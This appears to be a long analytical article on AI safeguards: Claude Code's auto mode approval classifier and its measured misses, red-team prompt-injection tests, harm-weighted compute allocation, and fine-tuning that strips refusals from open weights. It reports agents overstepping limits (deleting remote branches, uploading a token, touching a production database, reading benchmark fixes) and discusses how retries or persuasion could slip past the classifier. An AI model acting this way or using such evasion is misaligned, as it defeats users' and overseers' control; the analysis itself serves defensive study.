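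The document includes no measurements, so it can't show whether people in distress fared better. A useful test would have clinicians compare answers to the same messages from the original model and both destinations, without knowing which model wrote each one. It would also include ordinary emotional messages, to measure the harm from false alarms.

The change still shows why routing depends on training, since even a router that recognises every distressed message does no good if the second model answers badly. The earlier formula can illustrate this with invented figures, where harm is now the share of distressed messages that get a poor answer.

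| Setup | Messages the router misses | Poor answers, original model | Poor answers, second model | Poor answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No router | – | 20% | – | 20% |
| Router | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| Better router | 5% | 20% | 5% | 5.75% |
| Better second model | 20% | 20% | 2% | 5.6% |
| Original model trained to match the second | – | 5% | – | 5% |

In this example, improving the second model helps about as much as catching most of the messages the router misses. Training the original model to the same standard works slightly better than either and removes the need for a router, but this training may also change the model's personality for everyone, which many GPT-4o users did not want. Routing limits that change to flagged messages.

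Anthropic handled a similar weakness without switching models. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found in tests that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected this by changing the instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's app, and it planned to address the problem when training later models. The new instructions were quick to add and did not single out any user. But they applied only in Anthropic's app, so developers who used the model in their own products had to write similar instructions themselves.

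OpenAI also planned to route users by age. Its October document describes a system that would estimate whether a user is under 18 and, if so, give them a version of ChatGPT with less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play. If the system was unsure, it would treat the user as a minor, just as Fable 5's safety margin applies the stricter treatment to uncertain cases. Adults misjudged as minors would have to accept the restrictions or give OpenAI proof of their age to lift them.

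## Approving an agent's actions in stages: Claude Code's auto mode

Chat classifiers look for dangerous text, but an agent can do damage with a command that looks ordinary. For example, a command that deletes a folder may be what one user wanted but destroy files that another user needed. A check on actions therefore has to assess both what the action will do and whether the user authorised it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally left this to the user and asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a cascade built around a language model makes most of these decisions.

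### Approval fatigue

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. By August, the acceptance rate was 97%.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless, because if 99% of commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would accept 99% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports better evidence of how closely users review requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

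An operator can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. This is safer than turning off permission prompts, but someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation.

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to guard against honest mistakes and overeager agents, which try to help but go beyond what the user approved. In past incidents, without any attacker or malicious request, Claude deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database.

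### One command through three tiers

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a code repository. Claude lists the branches on the shared server and writes a command to delete those that match a pattern. Before the command can run, it goes through up to three tiers:

1. The first tier allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, along with actions covered by the user's own rules. The delete command is not among them.
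2. The second tier allows file edits inside the project folder, because users can review them through version control. The delete command affects a remote server, so it doesn't qualify.
3. The third tier sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

The classifier has two stages. In the first, a language model outputs a single token, "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the output is "no", the command runs. If it is "yes", the same model reviews the same information, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. In this example, the classifier should block the command, because the deletion can't be undone and the user may have meant to delete only the branches on their own computer.

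Some users have rules that allow any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python. Auto mode suspends these rules because the first tier would otherwise approve the most dangerous commands without sending them to the classifier.

Only the final instruction differs between the two stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from reading the prompt. The computation it adds is mainly for reasoning. Anthropic gives no figure for the overall compute overhead, but according to its current documentation, each classifier request sends part of the conversation and makes the action wait for a reply. Reads and most project edits avoid this delay.

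The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Its policy is in its prompt, which contains more than 20 default rules for blocking, some exceptions, and a description of the systems the user trusts. Companies can edit these parts without retraining the model, but the quality of each decision still depends on the model that applies them.

### What the classifier does not see

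In the original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations and the tool results.

Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removed the tool results because they might contain a prompt injection. If an injected prompt on a web page causes the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the page but can still detect that the user didn't ask for the transfer.

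Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages to judge what they have authorised.

Because of this restriction, if Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found the job in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some of the information. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software runs its own check of the repository and gives the classifier the result.

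The main agent still has to read tool results, so a separate probe scans them first. If the probe detects a likely injection, it adds a warning to the agent to treat the content as suspect and follow the user's original request. An attacker would have to get past this probe, redirect the agent, and then get it to propose an action that the classifier approves as authorised.

### After a denial

After a denial, the session continues, and Claude receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. For the branch request, it could delete only local branches or ask which remote ones the user meant. A false alarm therefore usually results in one extra attempt.

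After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. This limits how many times an agent can reword a dangerous command and try again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 84% in ten. The attempts may not be independent, though, because the classifier may block every version for the same reason.

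When no user was present to answer, the original software stopped the agent at this limit. According to the current documentation, the software still blocks the action but lets Claude keep working. This makes long unattended jobs less likely to fail because of false alarms, but it also removes the firm stop.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

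| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but roughly tripled the misses. This follows from the order of the checks. The second stage never sees an action that the first stage allowed, so it can't correct the first stage's misses. It can only confirm a flag or clear it, and sometimes it clears a correct one. If m1 is the first stage's false-negative rate and m2 is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage clears, then

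overall false-negative rate = m1 + (1 − m1) × m2

The second stage wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had flagged (solving 17% = 6.6% + 93.4% × m2 for m2) and about 4% of the flagged data leaks. It also cleared about 95% of the false alarms, cutting the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It was therefore good at separating false alarms from dangerous actions, but its mistakes still raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

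In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix that did more good than harm.

The 17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and matches nine misses. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to find every true rate p that would make the observed 17.3% unsurprising:

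|0.173 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/52)

The factor 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. Solving for p gives a range from about 9% to 30% for the share of dangerous actions the classifier might miss. The 6.6% for the first stage doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. The test set contains only actions that employees noticed, so it may leave out subtle mistakes. The data-leak result is more precise but comes from invented examples. The false-positive rate comes from Anthropic's own staff and may differ for other users.

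### Ambiguous requests and unchecked edits

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used much harder cases. Each of its 128 prompts about managing software systems made the user's aim clear but left the target, the possible damage or the level of risk vague. In trying to carry them out, the agent took 253 actions that changed something.

Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because the second tier allowed edits inside the project folder without running the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in these tasks.

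The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it, with a false-negative rate of 70.3% and a false-positive rate of 31.9%. These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose requests where authorisation was hard to judge. They do show that error rates depend heavily on how precisely users write their instructions. A better classifier could not solve the separate problem of edits that never reach it. Anthropic's current version sends edits to certain protected files to the classifier but still allows most project edits automatically.

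### Checking what a command does

Even a clear command may not show what it will do. For example, a developer might run a standard command to delete temporary build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command can be harmless in one folder and destroy the source code in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to keep the result:

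1. The software saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the command there with the network disabled, and records changed files, attempted connections and access to passwords.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the software keeps the changes and shows the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

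The researchers compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code on two benchmarks. Both used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna to approve commands. The first benchmark, SABER, contained 682 tasks with various risks. The second contained 102 dangerous tasks, in which a program the user had asked the agent to run concealed harmful behaviour, and a harmless version of each that looked the same from outside.

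| Approval method | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, hidden behaviour | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Because the models were the same, the difference came largely from the information available to the approver. Anthropic's product uses its own models, so these are not its error rates. But no model can distinguish two identical commands if the difference is in a file it hasn't seen. In a separate test outside Claude Code, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it read the conversation without the report of effects, and 1.0% when it had the report.

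The sandbox added only about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, compared with about three seconds for the approver itself, with or without the report. But restoring a workspace can't unsend an email or undo a change to an outside service, so the software has to block or simulate such effects during the trial. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions until after the trial. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to Caper.

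### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026. Its main evidence was a study with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw one planted command, so the comparison included 1,053 decisions.

Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier. The company reports the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the rest of this table follows:

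| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Having an inattentive person also approve every command would therefore have added many interruptions and very little safety.

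The results are also consistent with approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

However, the testers worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Developers might read more carefully when they could lose a real database, but being watched might also have made the testers more careful than usual, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

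The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real mistakes. Each was clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager agent's action often looks like a reasonable next step. That could explain part of the gap between the 11% of commands missed here and the 17% missed in March, although Anthropic had also changed the classifier. The study tested only dangerous commands and did not measure false alarms, so a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

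Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from users who allowed it to analyse their sessions. A model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the controlled study, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands manually may have been doing riskier work. That could account for some of the difference.

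Usage figures can also be hard to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions if each session contained 26 harmless actions. Someone would have to examine the denials to find out how many were correct.

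### Outside attacks

Before the August change, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo repeated the test, adding attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets of attacks, the false-negative rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught.

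Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a trade-off over how much a monitor should see. More context helps the monitor judge an action, but it raises costs and creates another route for prompt injections. The timing of checks involves a similar trade-off. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it may stop harmless work, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

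Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injections against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% with full access and no review.

Even with no successes in 720 independent attempts, the true success rate could be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario usually ended the same way, the test was closer to 72 independent attempts, and the rate could be about 4%. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, so a determined attacker could have prepared better ones for the models tested.

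The test gives little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Most of the protection in this test came from the main models, probably because of their training. A runtime check had a larger effect on Codex, but attacks on Codex with the check still succeeded far more often than attacks on the Claude models with permission checks off. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, which may have changed the comparison.

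Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time, as Willison (2026) recounts. Willison agrees with Rehberger that anyone at risk of attack should run agents in a sandbox with limited network access. A sandbox can contain the damage after a classifier makes a mistake, as long as the agent can't access valuable data or passwords inside it.

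### Who auto mode replaces

Whether auto mode makes an agent safer depends on what it replaces. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions. With no checks, all 100 go ahead. A user who performs like the August testers lets through about 86. Auto mode lets through 11 at its August rate, or 17 at its March rate. A hypothetical careful reviewer who misses 5% lets through five.

In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, and for tasks that didn't merit careful review. It acknowledged that the mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who examined every action carefully. The August decision extended auto mode to many users who had never turned the checks off. The study of testers supports this change if most of those users approve requests out of habit, but it included no group of careful reviewers working on systems they knew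 well.

Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent evidence.

People may also use an agent differently once they stop approving each step. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. At the August rates, the testers let through 86.4% of dangerous actions and auto mode let through 11%, so auto mode would let through as much harm as the testers if agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous actions. Longer runs need not increase the number that much, but the total risk depends on how many dangerous actions agents attempt as well as on the miss rate per action.

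Users can supervise an agent without approving every command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. Supervising this way lets users focus on moments when something looks wrong, but it requires someone to be watching.

Some companies combine auto mode with manual review. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on production infrastructure. At the healthcare company Garner Health, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, where the harm from even one missed action could outweigh all the time that auto mode saves.

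## Spending extra compute where mistakes cost most

An operator can ration compute the way it rations attention when it reviews only an agent's riskiest changes by hand. If its budget covers a stronger model, or extra attempts, for only a quarter of its tasks, it has to choose those tasks, preferably before work on any of them begins.

Most methods pick the tasks where extra compute should raise average accuracy the most. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple rule for repeated attempts. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt and has already had k attempts, one more raises the chance of at least one success by

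p × (1 − p)^k

When p is 0.5, the first attempt adds 50 percentage points but the fourth adds only about 6. When p is 0.1, the fourth adds about 7, so after three attempts at each question, another attempt helps more on the harder one. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a learned allocation raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 5 to 6 points compared with giving every question an equal budget. Akhauri and Abdelfattah's controller applies a similar idea to single tokens.

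These methods treat all mistakes as equally bad. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, June 2026) proposes ranking tasks by the harm that a failure would do. A coding assistant's mistake in a documentation fix may briefly confuse some users, while a mistake in a database migration may corrupt data that takes weeks to recover.

### Harm multiplied by gain

He and colleagues give each task x a weight w for the harm of failure. The scheduler then chooses a level of compute T(x) for each task to

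minimise the sum of w × [1 − p(correct | x, T(x))], with total compute no greater than B

Suppose each task can run at a low or high level of compute, and Δ is how much the high level raises the probability of success. If failure would cause harm w, upgrading the task reduces expected harm by w × Δ. If every upgrade uses the same amount of compute, the best plan is to upgrade the tasks with the largest w × Δ until the budget runs out.

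Here is an invented example with enough compute for one upgrade.

| Task | Harm of failure (w) | Success, cheap | Success, premium | Gain (Δ) | w × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a help page | 1 | 30% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Fix totals in a sales report | 10 | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Migrate a customer database | 50 | 5% | 7% | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The sales report is the best choice for the upgrade, but ranking by gain selects the help page and ranking by harm selects the migration. Ranking by harm wastes the upgrade because the migration nearly always fails even with premium compute. A failed migration does five times as much harm as a failed report, so the report should get the upgrade only if its gain is more than five times as large. If premium compute raised the migration's success rate by more than 8 points, ranking by harm would be right. Ignoring the gain is therefore safest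 when harms vary widely between tasks and gains do not.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes setting a maximum probability for each severe harm instead of giving it a price. An operator would first rule out any system that exceeds a limit, then compare the costs of the rest. Even with premium compute, the migration fails 93% of the time, so under almost any such limit it should go to a person.

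### Why the scheduler ignores the gain

In practice, He and colleagues rank tasks by predicted harm alone because they could not predict how much each task would gain from a more advanced system. They asked two language models to forecast how well a basic and an advanced system would do on each task, but the forecast and actual gains were almost uncorrelated (−0.07 to +0.05). Difficulty could not substitute for predicted gain either. On their main set of tasks, harder tasks gained less (a correlation of −0.78) because even the strongest systems failed on many of the hardest.

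Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, found a similar problem when they ran gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics in four ways. On the test problems, a direct answer used about 18,000 tokens on average and was right 56.3% of the time. Self-correction used 48,000 tokens and reached 78.5%. Two methods with several cooperating agents used 402,000 and 622,000 tokens and reached 84.9% and 88.9%. The model could judge fairly well whether its direct answer was wrong, but its estimates were much less useful for finding the problems that only the methods using more tokens would solve. A rule that applied self-correction only when the model had low confidence solved 78.0% with 45,000 tokens, about 3,000 fewer than self-correcting every answer.

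Reasoning models do not reliably give more compute to more important tasks on their own. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams in which up to 20 questions shared one token budget. The points available for a question had almost no effect on how much reasoning it received. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and neglected the later ones. He et al. found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, reasoning about 20% longer on high-harm tasks than on low-harm ones, but they found no such difference in Qwen3-8B. An operator who wants more compute spent on higher-harm tasks therefore needs a scheduler outside the model.

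### The test on software bugs

The main experiment by He and colleagues used 300 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a programming benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, read each report with its correct fix and rated the harm of a failed repair as low, medium or high, with weights of 0, 1 and 2. It rated 44 tasks high. For scheduling, the same model rated the tasks again from the reports alone, because a real scheduler would not have the fix. The model needed no further training.

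The experiment reused published results from 16 coding systems. The four weakest served as the basic level and the four strongest as the premium level. Each method could move 75 tasks up to the premium level.

| How the method chose tasks | High-harm tasks solved | All tasks solved | Harm-weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 19.4% | 18.0% | 231.2 |
| Actual difficulty | 6.8% | 5.4% | 268.3 |
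| Predicted difficulty | 29.0% | 18.1% | 224.0 |
| Predicted harm | 51.1% | 18.4% | 209.8 |
| Predicted harm × actual gain | 50.6% | 27.4% | 186.0 |

Ranking by predicted harm solved about 14 more of the 44 high-harm tasks than random selection did, and about 13 fewer of the other 256, so the total barely changed. He and colleagues report a 21.8% reduction in harm-weighted failures, but that is relative to ranking by actual difficulty, which did worse than random selection. Relative to random selection, the reduction is 9.3%.

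The last row indicates how much the scheduler loses by ignoring the gain. With the same 75 upgrades, it could have solved many more tasks overall and almost as many high-harm ones. No operator could choose upgrades this way, though, because it requires knowing the results in advance. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same results to choose the tasks and score them.

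An upgrade in this experiment meant a stronger system, so the researchers ran another experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, giving it eight attempts at some tasks and one at the rest. Allocating the extra attempts by predicted harm reduced harm-weighted failures by 9.7% compared with allocating them at random. Going from one attempt to eight raised the success rate from 14.2% to 37.0%, but larger thinking budgets brought no consistent improvement.

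### How reliable are the harm ratings?

Using only the bug reports, the predictor rated 39 of the 44 high-harm tasks high, five medium and none low, a result He et al. emphasise. But it rated 84 tasks high and only 75 upgrades were available, so the five rated medium got no upgrade. Some of the 39 probably missed out too, because upgrades went to tasks wrongly rated high.

The ratings also depend on the judge. A DeepSeek model rated 54.7% of the same 300 tasks high-harm, compared with Qwen's 14.7%. When nearly every task is rated high-harm, a ranking by harm can barely distinguish between them. On a second set of 140 database tasks, choosing by predicted harm did no better than chance under DeepSeek's ratings.

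There is some evidence that Qwen's ratings reflect real stakes. Software maintainers had copied the fix into older versions of their programs for 41.9% of the bugs Qwen rated high-harm and 8.3% of those it rated low-harm. Stakes also depend on where the code runs. The researchers told two judges that the code belonged either to a hobby project or to a safety-critical control system. Between the two settings, the quarter of tasks rated most harmful overlapped by only 36% for one judge and 52% for the other, so a scheduler needs information about how its operator will use the code. Abbas and colleagues warn that operators may count their own losses and overlook harm to other people. They want operators to publish their harm estimates and limits, with reasons, so that others can challenge them.

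Ranking by difficulty worked better than ranking by harm on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because premium compute helped most with the hardest questions. Ranking by harm did better there only when the worst failures were assigned invented harm values roughly 30 times those of the mildest. On financial questions from FinQA, premium models were hardly better than cheap ones, and the choice of ranking made little difference.

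### Can a hundredfold cost be affordable?

A safety tax is the extra cost of making an AI system safe, or "aligned", as the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* puts it. A common objection to expensive safeguards is that companies that pay a high tax will lose business to those that don't. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that the objection assumes the tax applies to every action. A company could instead reserve very expensive treatment, such as many extra checks or a more thoroughly vetted model, for the few actions that could be catastrophic.

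If the treatment multiplies an action's cost by m, and the operator applies it to a share s of actions, then

overhead = s × (m − 1)

If 0.1% of actions (s) use 100 times the usual compute (m), total compute rises by 9.9%. At 1% of actions it roughly doubles, and at 5% it is almost six times as high. The argument therefore depends on the selector choosing only a very small share of actions.

False alarms also count towards s. Suppose 0.1% of actions are dangerous, each would do the same harm, and the treatment prevents 99% of the harm from those it covers. The table uses the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode's classifier in March 2026 and excludes the selector's own compute.

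| Selector | Actions treated | Overhead | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.10% | 9.9% | 1% |
| Auto mode's rates, both stages | 0.48% | 48% | 18% |
| Auto mode's rates, first stage only | 8.6% | 850% | 8% |
| None (treat everything) | 100% | 9,900% | 1% |

With both stages, there are almost five false alarms for every dangerous action caught. Most of the remaining harm comes from missed actions, which a better treatment wouldn't help because they never receive it. Preventing 99.9% of the harm from caught actions instead of 99% would lower the remaining harm only from 17.8% to 17.1%. Cutting the selector's false-negative rate from 17% to 10% would lower it to 10.9%.

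The formula also assumes that all actions use the same amount of compute. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing for agents, multi-turn queries made up 1.5% of queries but 69% of the router's spending. If dangerous actions use ten times as much compute as others, even a perfect selector that treats 0.1% of actions would nearly double the total compute.

Gooen also suggests designing work so that critical actions pass through a few narrow points, much as companies give only a few employees direct access to the bank account. If a single vetted agent holds the password to a production database, the system doesn't need a classifier to predict which commands might damage it. This is the more convincing part of the proposal, because access rules can be much more reliable than predictions of harm.

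Neither approach works well if the danger is spread over many ordinary actions. Gooen accepts that this can happen but doubts that it usually does. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a fleet of agents whose separate checks approved every action, but the actions together exceeded the fleet's limit on irreversible risk by up to 48 times. The proposed remedy keeps a running total of risk for the whole fleet and blocks any action that would push the total over the limit.

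### What higher effort costs

Extra compute is worth using on a critical task only if it improves the result. The easiest way to use more is to raise a model's effort setting. In earlier experiments, this made some answers safer and left others unchanged. Its effect on ordinary task success is also mixed.

Higher effort often raises average scores. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% with about 2.5 times as many output tokens. But higher effort can also make each correct answer more expensive. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 competition mathematics problems and found that a correct answer cost $0.087 at high effort and $0.077 when the request omitted the effort setting.

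*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels for eight models on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of such a task on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The agent called the model about 28 times instead of 15, and each call had to process a growing history. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, because it made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

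A model can also fail at higher effort on tasks it solves at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance may explain these changes.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from finding existing answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro files included a history that could contain the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59.1% of the 44 tasks at each setting.

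An operator can compare the cost of extra effort with the harm it might prevent. Suppose higher effort adds $0.97 to the cost of a task, as it did for Sol's solved programming tasks. If it lowers the chance of failure by 5 percentage points, it is worth paying for when a failure would cost more than $19.40. If it lowers the chance by only 1 point, that threshold rises to $97. A faulty database migration could easily cost more than that, so even a 1-point reduction would justify the expense, but effort that doesn't reduce the chance of failure is wasted however serious the harm.

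Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after an external check finds a failure. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 88.6% of tasks this way, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest setting tested, and the cost was 17.4% lower. Part of the improvement comes from the second attempt. In a separate analysis of longer programming tasks, Sol succeeded 76.8% of the time at $3.80 per task when it started low and retried at extra-high. With two tries at extra-high, it succeeded 79.9% of the time at $6.04 per task.

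The user's waiting time can matter more than the model charges. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, starting low saved 4.8% in model charges alone, and 19.5% when the researchers also counted waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. The second figure assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works.

Starting with a low compute budget is safe only if the check finds a failure before it does any damage. For actions that can't be undone, the operator has to decide on extra compute or human review before the first attempt.

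## When the safeguard has to be in the weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta has done with Llama, or someone steals them, whoever runs the copy can leave out every runtime measure. Only the effects of training remain, and whoever has the weights can train the model further.

A developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that developers can publish a guard model alongside the main one. This helps honest users avoid accidents, but anyone else can switch it off. A skilled group also needs to remove a model's trained safeguards only once, because it can then publish the altered copy for people who couldn't have done the work themselves.

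Theft could weaken a model's safeguards even more, because a company that keeps its weights private may rely mostly on external checks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief would then get a model with little protection against jailbreaks.

### How further training removes refusals

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, sometimes only ten, can make a safety-trained model comply with dangerous requests. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, as in the *HyperSafe* experiments. This is likely because safety training mostly teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has, so a little more training can make the model reveal it.

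The problem remains in 2026. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with published defences against tampering. It used nine kinds of attack, with an automatic search for the most damaging settings of each. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a broken model may stop refusing yet be useless to an attacker. Every model could be pushed above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test, fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples took a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights to 0.93.

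Many proposed defences try to prepare the weights for such attacks. One common design simulates an attack during safety training:

loss = ordinary loss(θ) + penalty(θ′)

Here θ′ stands for the weights after a short simulated attack, and the penalty is large if the attacked model has become harmful. Other designs try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with nothing useful. Both approaches require the developer to decide in advance what an attack looks like, including how long it lasts, but the attacker sees the finished weights and can train for longer.

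*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences to each of four models, then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run went through the examples three times. All 72 models became more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

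Some defences were stronger than others. One kept the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr low throughout, and in several other runs the attack succeeded only by making the model less capable. But a defence can also make a model less capable by itself. In *TamperBench*, a defence called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score of a Llama 3 model by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on the general-knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

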